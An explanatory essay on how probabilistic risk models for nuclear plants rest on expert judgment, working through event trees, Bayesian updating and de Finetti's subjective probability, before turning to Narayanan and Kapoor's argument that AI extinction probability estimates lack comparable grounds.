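# Does every probabilistic risk model rest on expert judgment, and are AI risk estimates different?

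## What a probabilistic risk model is and where judgment enters it

A probabilistic risk model is a structured account of what can go wrong, how likely each course of events is and how bad the result would be. The first comprehensive one for nuclear power plants was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Engineers have since built similar models for spacecraft, waste repositories and incinerators that destroy chemical weapons. All of these models try to estimate the chance of accidents so rare that counting past cases can't provide it. In recent years researchers and forecasters have also published probabilities for a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction.

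Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that AI risk estimates are guesses, whereas most other risk estimates rest on past observations or theory. An older tradition in risk analysis holds that every probability in a risk assessment is a degree of belief, including those in reactor studies. If the older tradition is right, the objection that AI estimates are "only judgment" applies to every risk model, so it no longer seems to count against AI estimates in particular. Whether the objection still counts against them depends on what "judgment" means, which is easier to see by building a small risk model.

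### Three questions and a list

The definition of risk that the NRC uses comes from two engineering consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole list:

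*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, … *N*

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it discards the list of scenarios. One certain death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths both come to one expected death, but few people would call them the same risk. People still use the formula, even in some NRC documents, because a single number is easy to compare with a safety target.

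To fill in the list for a complicated machine, analysts draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, meaning a disturbance to normal operation such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Every path through the tree is one scenario. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) illustrates this with a parachute jump. The main chute either opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve either opens or fails. The jumper dies in only one of the three scenarios. A fault tree starts from a failure, say of the reserve chute, and works back to its possible causes, such as a tangled canopy, a broken rip cord or a dead battery in the automatic release.

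Suppose that a cooling pipe in an imaginary plant breaks with a frequency of 0.01 a year, or once a century on average. A main pump should then supply emergency water, but it fails to do so with probability 0.1. If it does fail, a backup pump should take over, and the backup fails with probability 0.05.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, main pump works | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | Repairs |
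| Pipe breaks, main pump fails, backup works | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.00095 | Repairs and a long shutdown |
| Pipe breaks, both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | Damaged reactor core |

The bottom line means one damaged core in 20,000 years of operation, if the two pumps fail independently. The 0.05 might come from a fault tree. If the backup fails whenever its motor does not start (probability 0.02) or its valve sticks shut (0.03), the chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or just under 0.05. A real plant model contains thousands of scenarios. Analysts add up the frequencies of all those that end in the same outcome, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

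This approach, called decomposition, involves splitting one uncertain event into steps or parts, estimating their probabilities separately and then combining them. Nobody has 20,000 years of records on this plant, but there are many records of pumps starting or failing to start. Analysts therefore extend a fault tree downwards until they reach components or operator actions for which they have failure data.

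### Frequencies, beliefs and evidence

A frequency is how often an event occurs, or would occur, in repeated trials or years of operation. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a plant that loses its outside electricity supply with a frequency of 0.05 a year. The average gap between losses is 20 years, but any particular gap may be much shorter or longer. When the frequency is very small, the average gap is a theoretical notion, but it is still useful for calculating the probability of an accident within a given period. If events occur at random and at a constant yearly rate λ, the probability of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). For the damaged core above, this probability is about 0.002 over 40 years of operation.

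A degree of belief, or subjective probability, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident someone is in a claim, given what they know. The claim can be about a single event that will never repeat, such as the success of a particular mission to Mars, or about a frequency. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, thought this combination of probability and frequency was the most useful. For example, a pump has some failure frequency that the analyst does not know exactly, so the analyst spreads probability over the values it might have. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the analyst is 90 percent confident that a plant's core damage frequency lies between one in a million and one in ten thousand a year. The width of that range, a factor of 100, reflects the analyst's knowledge of the frequency, which is itself a property of the plant.

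Evidence narrows such ranges. The probability someone holds before taking account of a body of evidence is the prior, and the probability they hold afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them. For a claim *A* and evidence *E*,

p(*A* given *E*) = p(*A*) × p(*E* given *A*) / p(*E*)

so a claim gains credit when the evidence was more to be expected if the claim is true than it was overall. A typical prior in reactor work is the failure rate of some type of pump across the whole industry, which the analyst then updates with the record of one plant. To take invented figures, let the prior carry as much weight as 5 failures in 100 starts, and let the plant's own pump start 100 times without failing. The posterior estimate is 5 in 200, or 0.025, half the industry rate. Had the analyst given the industry record ten times the weight, the same hundred clean starts would have moved the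 estimate only to about 0.045.

### Where someone had to judge

Anyone can check the multiplication that gives 0.00005 a year, but someone first had to decide which scenarios to include. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that the real list of possible accidents is infinite, that any analyst's list is finite, and that the trouble will come from something nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and proposed adding an "other" category with its own probability. The analyst has at least one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, since any accident that had happened would already be listed under its own name. Replacing a vague worry with a number is progress, but someone still has to choose the prior, and a short record without such accidents constrains the probability only loosely.

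Such omissions do occur. The Reactor Safety Study gave only cursory treatment to the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and detailed fire models appeared in later studies, after engineers had learned from that fire. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003), a defence of the method by one of its leading practitioners, lists things the models of the time handled badly or not at all, including operator actions that make an accident worse, faults in digital software, and a plant's safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2000), an advocacy group critical of the industry, complained that analysts treated reactor pressure vessels as unable to fail, although embrittlement had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. Leaving out vessel failure was a judgment, though it may have mattered less than the critics feared, because NRC-backed studies later modelled embrittlement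 and put the risk of a cracked vessel well below earlier estimates.

Assuming that the pumps fail independently can make the estimated risk several times too low. Suppose both run on the same electricity supply, and that the supply is also down on 2 percent of the occasions when the pipe breaks. Both pumps then fail together at least 2 percent of the time, and the core damage frequency is at least 0.0002 a year, four times the original answer, even if each pump's own failure probability is still 0.1 or 0.05. In the worst case, where the backup fails only when the main pump does too, the frequency rises to 0.0005 a year, ten times the original. Engineers call failures with a shared origin common-cause failures; a standard example is bad fuel oil that stops two emergency diesel generators. They model these failures with some care among similar components in one system. Across different systems,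 they usually choose to leave them out of the model, on the ground that operating conditions differ, with earthquakes as a possible exception.

Judgment also enters through the probabilities in the model. Apostolakis says that analysts evaluate them with all available evidence, "primarily past experience and expert judgment", and the mixture varies from one number to the next. For pumps, Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* draws on failure reports from US commercial plants for 1998 to 2022, and treats failures to start separately from failures after starting. An analyst can therefore look up the chance that a motor-driven pump fails to start. There may be no such record for the behaviour of molten fuel late in an accident, so the analyst asks somebody who knows the physics. The NRC distinguishes expert judgment, which may be no more than one engineer's opinion,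 from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from several experts and combining them.

Even when a number is well documented, an analyst must decide whether it applies. A reference class is the set of past cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to a new one to estimate its chance. A car insurer might use drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car, and no rule determines where to stop. Siu and colleagues argue that the world's record of reactor accidents is a poor reference class for any one American plant, because using it means treating all plants as interchangeable, when designs differ and owners have made major safety improvements over the decades. They think the same assumption is approximately valid for components, so a pump in one plant is a fair guide to a similar pump in another. This is reasonable, and the case for decomposition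 depends on the parts having better reference classes than the whole.

### Three senses of "rests on judgment"

The word "judgment" has been covering three different things.

A probability is a judgment in meaning if it expresses someone's state of knowledge. On this reading, the 0.1 for the main pump describes what the analyst has reason to expect, no matter how many pumps the analyst had counted. But Hansson (2004) maintains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that all the major variants of technological risk analysis interpret probabilities as objective frequencies or propensities (a system's built-in tendencies to behave in certain ways), not merely as degrees of belief. This is too sweeping for nuclear practice. Bayesian estimates are routine in reactor studies, and the NRC's glossary describes a Bayesian estimate of an event's probability as based on a belief rather than on a ratio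 of occurrences.

Judgment in construction covers the analyst's choices of scenarios, model structure, data sources and assumptions. Examples are the missing fires and the assumption that the two pumps are independent. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) examines how far engineers can trust experts' intuitions. He lists several tasks that require this kind of judgment: confirming that no cause is missing from a fault tree, checking its logic, and pruning branches too improbable to matter. He observes that an expert who declares a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with complete trees they have seen before, which helps little in spotting an omission nobody has encountered.

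Judgment serves as an input when an expert supplies a number that no measurement or calculation yields. Strigini's list includes this kind of judgment too, such as an opinion on whether a value for the probability of some human error is realistic. In the extreme case, there is hardly any model, and the expert reviews mixed evidence and states the final probability directly.

A probability can be a degree of belief without coming from an expert's judgment. Suppose a pump has failed 50 times in 10,000 recorded starts. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief will say their confidence that the pump will fail next time is 0.005, and someone who treats it as a frequency will estimate the frequency of failure at 0.005. They disagree about what the number means, but both got it from the records rather than from an expert. Kaplan, who called himself an extremist Bayesian, held that every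 probability is a state of mind, yet he wanted personal opinion kept out of all of them. He argued that a probability, properly used, is the degree of confidence that the evidence dictates, with "no personality in it", and that two people with the same total evidence must arrive at the same figure.

Conversely, an engineer may believe that a pipe has an objective breaking frequency but, having no records, guess it. Some early reactor studies took the frequencies of their initiating events from expert judgment, and Siu and colleagues report that later statistical analysis produced lower values. When counts replaced the guesses, judgment as input largely disappeared from those estimates, but the meaning of the probabilities did not have to change.

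Even if every probability in a reactor model is a judgment, it doesn't follow that AI risk estimates, which are also judgments, are no worse founded. Every reactor probability is a judgment only in the sense that it expresses a degree of belief, and only for people who accept that reading of probability. The complaint about AI estimates is that their inputs are numbers someone made up because there was nothing to count. A person can accept that 0.005 for the pump and 0.1 for an AI catastrophe both express degrees of belief and still think that 10,000 starts support the first and very little supports the second.

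Critics of AI estimates can make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model is free of judgment because its inputs come from records. In the two-pump plant, the failure rates for the pipe and both pumps could all come from long, accurate records, and the answer could still be ten times too low because an analyst assumed that the pumps fail independently.

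## The view that every risk probability is a degree of belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the most thorough defence of the idea that a probability always expresses somebody's state of knowledge. His paper *On the Probability Concept* (1933) begins with a business budget. If someone could build a car in an hour for 30 lire and sell it at once for 100,000, they would be a millionaire within a day. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody would act on it because nobody believes the figures. De Finetti argued that a calculation becomes a budget only when somebody finds its assumptions likely. Figures from similar businesses matter because they make the assumptions more credible, and a sensible planner departs from them when conditions have changed.

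The same is true of the two-pump plant. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.1 by 0.05 gives 0.00005, but nobody can learn anything about a reactor from that result without believing that the three numbers fit its pipe and pumps.

### Odds that an opponent can't exploit

De Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, working independently in the 1920s, proposed measuring belief by betting. Gillies (2000) describes the procedure in *The subjective theory*. An engineer names a number for the claim that the main pump will fail when next needed. An opponent then chooses the stake and which side of the bet to take. If the engineer says 0.1 and the stake is $1,000, the opponent can either sell the engineer, for $100, a ticket that pays $1,000 if the pump fails, or buy the same ticket from the engineer at that price. Because the engineer doesn't know which side the opponent will take, naming a number above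 or below their real degree of belief could leave them with a bet they consider unfavorable.

The engineer's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 0.1 to the pump failing and 0.8 to it working will sell the two tickets for a total of $900 and then owe $1,000 whatever happens. For a less obvious inconsistency, suppose the engineer gives 0.1 to the main pump failing, 0.05 to the backup failing if the main pump has failed, and 0.02 to both failing. The opponent sells the engineer a $1,000 ticket on both pumps failing for $20. The opponent also buys two tickets from the engineer. One costs $50 and pays $1,000 if both pumps fail, with the $50 refunded if the main pump works. The other costs $5 and pays $50 if the main pump fails. The opponent's gains are as follows.

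| What happens | Ticket on both pumps | Ticket on the backup | Ticket on the main pump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump works | +$20 | refunded | −$5 | +$15 |
| Main pump fails, backup works | +$20 | −$50 | +$45 | +$15 |
| Both pumps fail | −$980 | +$950 | +$45 | +$15 |

The engineer can avoid this guaranteed loss only by assigning a probability of 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, to both pumps failing. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that, in general, a set of odds is safe from guaranteed loss, or "coherent", exactly when it obeys the standard rules of probability. On this account, the multiplication along an event tree needs no facts about repeated trials, because consistent belief requires it.

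Coherence does very little to determine the numbers that go into the tree. An engineer who assigns a probability of 0.9 to the main pump failing and 0.1 to it working is coherent. In *Bayesianism* (1974), de Finetti wrote that anyone forming a degree of belief must also take reasonable account of the objective data, including frequencies, symmetries and analogies. But he offered no formula for turning such data into a probability, and he didn't think one existed.

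### Recovering the unknown failure rate

Engineers usually say that a pump has a failure rate, that nobody knows it exactly, and that more records will bring the estimate closer to it. De Finetti thought this way of talking was confused. If a probability is a degree of belief, then an "unknown probability" is a belief that its owner is unaware of. He also thought it didn't help to define probability as the frequency that an endless series of trials would approach. He imagined a country in which infant mortality falls steadily towards zero. The limiting frequency of infant deaths is zero, but he pointed out that no insurance company could ignore the deaths of the next several years. A reactor's owners are in a similar position, because they care about what happens over some decades of operation rather than in an endless series of trials.

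He still had to explain why the engineers' way of talking works so well. His answer relies on exchangeability. A series of events is exchangeable for someone if the order of the results doesn't affect the probability they assign to them. With one failure in three starts, for instance, they consider it equally likely that the failure came first, second or third. This assumption is weaker than independence. Someone who thought the starts were independent could learn nothing about the next start from the pump's record, because independence means that past results don't change its probability.

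De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an unlimited series of starts as exchangeable has the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown failure rate θ, spreads belief over its possible values and treats the starts as independent once θ is given. For any particular sequence of *n* starts with *k* failures,

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^*k* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*) dμ(θ), taken over θ from 0 to 1,

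where μ describes how the person spreads their belief over the values of θ. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes the result as a mixture of coin-tossing experiments. It is as if somebody had picked one biased coin from a bag of differently biased coins and then tossed only that one. An engineer who has beliefs about nothing except pump starts may therefore speak of "the failure rate", estimate it and revise the estimate, without supposing that any such quantity exists.

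De Finetti gave an example in which the unknown proportion doesn't exist. An urn contains one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing white, white, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and the chance of white, black, white is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. Order makes no difference, so the draws are exchangeable. They have the same probabilities as draws from an ordinary urn whose fixed proportion of white balls is, as far as anyone knows, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Anyone could find that proportion by looking inside the ordinary urn, but the growing urn has no fixed proportion to find, and de Finetti called the θ that appears in the mathematics "mythical".

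So the theorem explains how belief alone can support talk of frequencies, but the engineer still has to judge that order is irrelevant. If a pump failed ten times in its first thousand starts, failures on the first ten suggest a fault since repaired, while failures on the last ten suggest that the pump is wearing out. An engineer who treats the starts as exchangeable will estimate a failure probability of 0.01 in both cases. Judging whether order matters is another form of the problem of choosing a reference class. The theorem also assumes an unlimited series, which no pump can provide, although it holds approximately for long finite ones.

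### Coupons in a basket

Kaplan and Garrick, whose three questions define risk for the NRC, brought a more conciliatory version of this view to engineers. They thought that the frequentists and the subjectivists were both right, and had argued for two centuries because they used one word for two ideas. They proposed calling one idea "frequency" and keeping "probability" for a state of confidence.

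People need a shared scale to tell each other how confident they are. Kaplan and Garrick imagined a basket of 1,000 coupons, numbered from 1 to 1,000 and thoroughly mixed, from which you are about to draw one blindfolded. You have a certain degree of confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and so does anyone else who knows the set-up. That degree of confidence is "probability 0.632". If you later say that your horse has a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, your listener knows how confident you are, even though the race will take place only once. Frequency serves here as a standard for measuring confidence.

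The basket comparison involves no money or opponent, so it is easier to apply to disasters. A core damage probability of 0.00005 corresponds to drawing the one marked coupon from a basket of 20,000. People probably can't feel the difference between that and one in 200,000. De Finetti thought that over-precise estimates were silly, but that a rough guess at the size of a probability, such as between one in ten million and one in a million, was still valuable.

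Kaplan and Garrick then combined the two ideas. They asked for the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin, which is a single number, and for the proportion of heads in the next 10,000 tosses. Nobody knows that proportion in advance, so the answer is a curve that spreads probability over its possible values. The average of the curve gives the probability for the next toss:

*p*(heads) = ∫ φ *p*(φ) dφ

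where φ is the frequency. You can't go the other way, from the single number to the curve. Imagine one backup pump that the analyst is sure fails 5 percent of the time, and another that comes either from a good batch with a failure frequency of 0.1 percent or from a bad batch with 9.9 percent, with even chances. The next start of either pump has a failure probability of 0.05. But a few hundred test starts would teach the analyst almost nothing about the first pump, whereas they would almost certainly reveal which batch the second came from.

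Whenever an analyst presented a risk estimate, people asked how confident the analyst was in it. Kaplan and Garrick could use the curve to answer them. If the estimate is already a degree of confidence, the question seems to be about confidence in one's confidence, and they doubted that this meant anything. But the question has a clear meaning if it is about an unknown frequency.

De Finetti would have accepted the curve for 10,000 tosses, because somebody could carry them out and count. Kaplan and Garrick's frequency for an event at one particular plant is harder to accept on his terms, because they defined it by a thought experiment in which the plant runs for "millions, and millions of years". *On a true value of risk* (Kozine, 2018) treats this as a real division among people who use subjective probability. De Finetti wanted to forbid talk of unknown probabilities as meaningless, while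 Kaplan and Garrick, among others, found uncertainty about them useful in practice. Most calculations are the same on either view, because de Finetti's theorem yields the same curve without the thought experiment.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that an analyst with too little data has nothing but probability to use. They described statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling the lack of it. They were responding to people who often told them that an analyst couldn't use probability when there was too little data.

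De Finetti repeated an anecdote from the British statistician Dennis Lindley that makes this less strange. A chemical engineer knew that a process might fail but didn't want to put a number on it. Lindley asked how much the engineer would pay for a device that made the process certain to work. The engineer found $10,000 laughable and $1,000 worth considering, and they settled on $750. If a failure would have cost $75,000, say, a price of $750 implies a probability of about 1 percent. People who decide how much to spend on safety are already acting on some probability, whether or not they write it down. In *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues formalize this link by matching Kaplan and Garrick's probabilities to a standard theory of choice in which a decision-maker weighs outcomes by subjective probabilities.

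This is a good argument for stating a number, but it does not make the number reliable. The engineer's 1 percent came out of bargaining, and it is only as good as what the engineer knew about the process.

### Whether measured frequencies are an exception

George Apostolakis, whose defence of reactor risk models came up earlier, thought that probability is a degree of belief for a pump with 10,000 recorded starts as much as for a horse race. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, by Flage, Aven and colleagues, quotes a 1990 paper in which he wrote that probability is "always a measure of degree of belief".

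Apostolakis held that there is only one kind of uncertainty, which comes from not knowing whether a claim is true, and that analysts divide it up for convenience. They routinely call the variation between one pump start and the next aleatory uncertainty, meaning randomness, and their ignorance of the pump's failure rate epistemic uncertainty, meaning lack of knowledge. Textbooks usually treat aleatory uncertainty as something that no amount of study can reduce. Suppose a pump fails "at random" in one start out of 200, and a mechanic then discovers that it fails whenever the oil is below a certain temperature. The failure probability of 0.005 described what people could predict before they looked at the oil, not any deep randomness in the pump.

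The statistician Robert Winkler reached a similar conclusion in 1996 by looking at how uncertainty is measured. Flage and colleagues report that he considered the distinction fundamentally flawed, though useful for modelling complex systems. He thought objectivity about real-world uncertainty was "elusive at best", because anyone who applies a relative frequency must first make assumptions that are ultimately subjective. To go from 50 failures in 10,000 starts to a probability of 0.005 for tomorrow, somebody must again assume exchangeability, meaning that the recorded starts resemble one another and that tomorrow's will resemble them.

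Winkler was right about this, but the assumption about the pump is a judgment made in constructing the model. Engineers can examine it, for example by comparing the failures in the first and second halves of the record. If the pump has never been started, an expert has to supply the number, and engineers can't examine it that way.

If every probability in a safety analysis is someone's belief, the analysis should explain whose belief it is and why anyone else should adopt it. In the simplest textbook case, one person both assesses the probabilities and makes the decision, so the beliefs in the calculation are the decision-maker's own. Flage and colleagues object that this rarely happens in practice. Analysts assess the risk, and then politicians or regulators, who may know little about the equipment and hold different views, decide what to do.

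Watson (1994), in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, gave the analysis a more modest role as a tool for argument. A regulator might use an event tree this way. If the regulator thinks a failure probability of 0.05 is too optimistic for the backup pump and prefers 0.2, the core damage frequency rises from 0.00005 to 0.0002 a year, and both sides can see which number they disagree about. But a result used this way has only as much authority as the reasons behind it, so the analyst cannot also claim that the plant's risk simply is 0.00005.

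### Must two people with the same evidence agree?

Kaplan and Garrick wanted risk probabilities to have more authority than that. To show how risk depends on knowledge, they used a case from Los Angeles in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into the box was safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. But they attributed such disagreements entirely to differences in information. Kaplan later insisted that the same total evidence must lead to the same probability. He and Garrick had already said so in their 1981 paper, taking the idea from the physicist Edwin Jaynes.

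De Finetti, as Gillies explains his view, thought that two perfectly reasonable people with the same evidence could still assign different probabilities, so one should speak of Ms A's probability or Mr B's, and never of *the* probability. Ramsey had already attacked an older version of the opposite view, held by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes believed that evidence supports a conclusion to a definite degree, and that people can perceive this logical relation at least some of the time. Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive it, and suspected that others couldn't either, because they so seldom agreed about it.

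Anyone who sides with Jaynes needs a rule that leads people with the same evidence to the same probability. This is hardest at the start, when they know almost nothing. The traditional rule is to spread belief evenly over the possibilities. De Finetti objected that what counts as "evenly" depends on how someone describes the possibilities. Suppose two analysts follow the rule, and both know only that a new type of pump fails somewhere between once in 10 starts and once in 1,000. The first spreads belief evenly over the failure rate, from 0.001 to 0.1, and concludes that the rate is above 0.01 with a probability of 91 percent. The second spreads belief evenly over the average number of starts per failure, from 10 to 1,000. A rate above 0.01 means fewer than 100 starts per failure, so this analyst gives it a probability of 9 percent.

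Jaynes and others proposed more refined rules for such cases, and these work for some well-structured problems, but nobody has produced one that would settle a dispute between two engineers about molten fuel. Kaplan and Garrick's principle is also hard to use in practice, because it applies to people with the same *total* evidence, and an engineer who has spent thirty years around pumps knows things that no colleague could get from a file. If two experts disagree, a defender of the principle can always say that their evidence was different, which makes the principle hard to refute.

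The two views of probability call for different responses when experts disagree. Suppose one expert puts the backup pump's failure probability at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.1. If evidence determines the answer, at least one of them lacks some information or has reasoned badly. They should then share their data and reasoning until they agree, because averaging the two numbers would carry a mistake into the result. If probability is personal, they may still disagree after sharing everything, even if neither has made a mistake. An analyst can then reasonably report both numbers and show how the conclusion changes between them. De Finetti himself suggested working with a sample of different opinions for this purpose. Analysts who want a single figure must combine the opinions, and Singpurwalla (2008), in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, warns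 them to allow for correlation between experts. For example, two engineers who learned from the same textbook provide less evidence than two independent experts would.

De Finetti has the better case in principle, because there is no known rule for deriving a single probability from a given set of evidence, and his opponents need one. Kaplan and Garrick's position is still good advice for running a meeting, since experts who believe they ought to agree will look harder for the reason they don't. Both sides expect enough data to bring most people's probabilities together, whatever they believed at first. There is no such data for accidents that have never happened, so the dispute matters most in the cases risk models exist to deal with.

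### Objections from Kyburg and from engineers

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg rejected the betting argument. He argued that a person needs only simple deduction, not degrees of belief, to refuse a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The engineer who gave 0.02 to both pumps failing can decline the three bets without changing any beliefs. Coherence would then limit which bets people should accept, with no obvious bearing on what they believe. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* raises another difficulty, which is that taking a bet can change the situation one is betting on. A plant manager who stands to lose a large sum if a pump fails will probably have it serviced, so the odds the manager accepts don't measure how likely the pump was to fail without the bet.

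In *Modelling uncertain inference*, Howson (2012) agrees with much of Kyburg's criticism but thinks that subjectivism can survive without the bets. De Finetti and Ramsey both suggested at times that the rules of probability are a kind of logic. Someone who believes that all pumps leak and that this pump doesn't leak has contradicted themselves, even if nobody can profit from the contradiction. Likewise, someone who gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 in the pump example has inconsistent beliefs. This reply seems sufficient for risk analysis, which needs the rules for combining probabilities and can take its scale from Kaplan and Garrick's basket.

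Kyburg also thought that evidence often supports only a range of probabilities. If an engineer has hardly any information about a valve, "somewhere between 0.01 and 0.2" may be the best answer, and a single number would be more precise than the information supports. According to *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011), de Finetti made only a few remarks about imprecise probabilities, most of them critical, and the theory he knew was little developed. He readily admitted that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he defended them as useful because the mathematics needs exact inputs and users can remember that the results are approximate.

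Flage and colleagues are more sympathetic to ranges, and reject the general claim that "probability is perfect". But they admit that experts may find it no easier to agree on the two ends of a range than on one number. When experts agree on a range, it may be too wide to guide a decision.

Working engineers have a simpler complaint, which is that priors are hard to justify. Aboura (2010), in *The Inapplicability of the Concept of Subjective Probability*, admires the elegance of the theory but reports that it is "still a hard sell in practice". When data are scarce, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and engineers start to doubt the whole method. Nobody cares where the prior came from when there are plenty of data, because it soon stops mattering. Aboura says that researchers have made very little progress on how to justify a prior, assess it, or calibrate the person who supplies it.

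One subjectivist reply, from de Finetti, is that refusing to state a prior doesn't make anyone more objective. He relied on a result by the statistician Abraham Wald about rules for making decisions from data. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Wald showed that, roughly speaking, every admissible rule is one that a person with some prior would choose. So an engineer who won't name a prior for a bridge but still decides how often to inspect it is either acting as if they had one or using a rule they could replace with one that never does worse and sometimes does better.

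There are also indirect ways to find out someone's prior. De Finetti mentions a person who claims an extraordinary ability. People can rarely say offhand how likely such a claim is, but they may be able to say how many successes in a row would bring them to even odds. If the person claims to call coin tosses without error, and someone would need ten correct calls to reach even odds, then that someone's prior was about one in a thousand, because a guesser calls ten tosses correctly once in 1,024 attempts. For a bridge, an engineer could ask how many years without a crack would make a new type of steel as trustworthy as the old.

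Singpurwalla concedes more to the critics. He notes that many people object to subjective probabilities in public policy, where some appearance of objectivity is essential. He recommends that analysts use frequency methods alongside Bayesian ones wherever they have hard data, question experts more than once to check that their answers are coherent, and test how much the results change when the priors do. Testing the priors this way would not have satisfied Aboura, since it doesn't justify any particular prior, but a regulator can use it to see when a result depends almost entirely on the prior.

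None of these replies makes up for missing data, and neither does frequentism. According to Singpurwalla, someone who accepts only frequencies can carry out a risk analysis only where there are hard data on the basic events, such as valve failures. Such a person can offer no probability for a terrorist attack. The engineers' complaint is therefore about using judgment as an input, and it applies under any interpretation of probability.

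### The same number on different grounds

Some degrees of belief are still better than others. When de Finetti asked his students to give odds on Italian football matches, he invited the porter to take part, and according to Gillies the porter nearly always did best. Everyone's odds were degrees of belief, and presumably most of the students could keep theirs coherent, but the porter knew more about football.

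Two people can state the same probability for very different reasons. Flage and colleagues write a subjective probability as P(*A* given *K*), where *K* is the assessor's background knowledge. One assessor may have reliable models, abundant data and broad agreement among experts, while another has strong assumptions and almost no data, and both can arrive at 0.3. Flage and colleagues therefore want analysts to report *K*, or its strength, together with the probability.

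Kaplan and Garrick's example illustrates the same point. The coupon and the horse both have a probability of 0.632, so by their definition you are equally confident about each. But learning that the horse is limping would change how confident you are about the race, while almost nothing you could learn before the draw would affect your confidence about the coupon.

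## The view that AI catastrophe estimates lack the grounds other risk estimates have

De Finetti's porter never had to explain his football odds, because people could judge them by the results. Someone who estimates the probability that AI will cause human extinction has no such results and must convince doubters in some other way. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine the ways a forecaster might do this and conclude that none works.

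### Induction, deduction and guesswork

The most common way to justify a risk estimate is induction, which means pointing to a reference class of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how closely the past resembles what the forecaster wants to predict. Coin tosses are at the easy end. Car accidents are harder, since a different dataset might change an insurer's estimate by 20 percent or so. Political events are harder still. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

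Extinction caused by AI is further along the spectrum than any of these. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and then lose control of it, and that we can learn nothing about that from these cases.

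A forecaster without past cases can try to deduce a probability from a model that both sides trust. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout at exactly two in three. He bases this on having worked out that the man is smashing busts of Napoleon to find a jewel inside one of them, rather than on statistics about burglars. Estimates of asteroid impacts similarly rely in part on deduction from physics. For AI, several researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than asteroid physics, and even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

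That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The forecaster states a probability and asks others to trust it. But intuition also has to draw on past cases or on some understanding of how the world works, so the forecaster still needs evidence, even without having to explain it. A good track record might be a reason to trust the forecaster, but skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Few people would believe a successful election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that an ordinary track record would almost never reveal that a forecaster exaggerates very rare risks.

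Engineering models mix these categories. In the two-pump plant, the fault tree is deductive, the pump failure rates are inductive, and an engineer may have estimated another number from experience. It is therefore more useful to ask how the analyst could justify each number to someone who doubted it than to classify the whole model. For the pump failure rates, the analyst could produce the records. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that someone who gives AI extinction a probability of 10 percent cannot justify that number over 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

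### What they concede

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", but they immediately add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". They write that there is never a clearly correct reference class, and that in practice the analyst always chooses one by intuition. They don't make the stronger claim, which some people do, that AI estimates are pure judgment and other risk estimates involve none.

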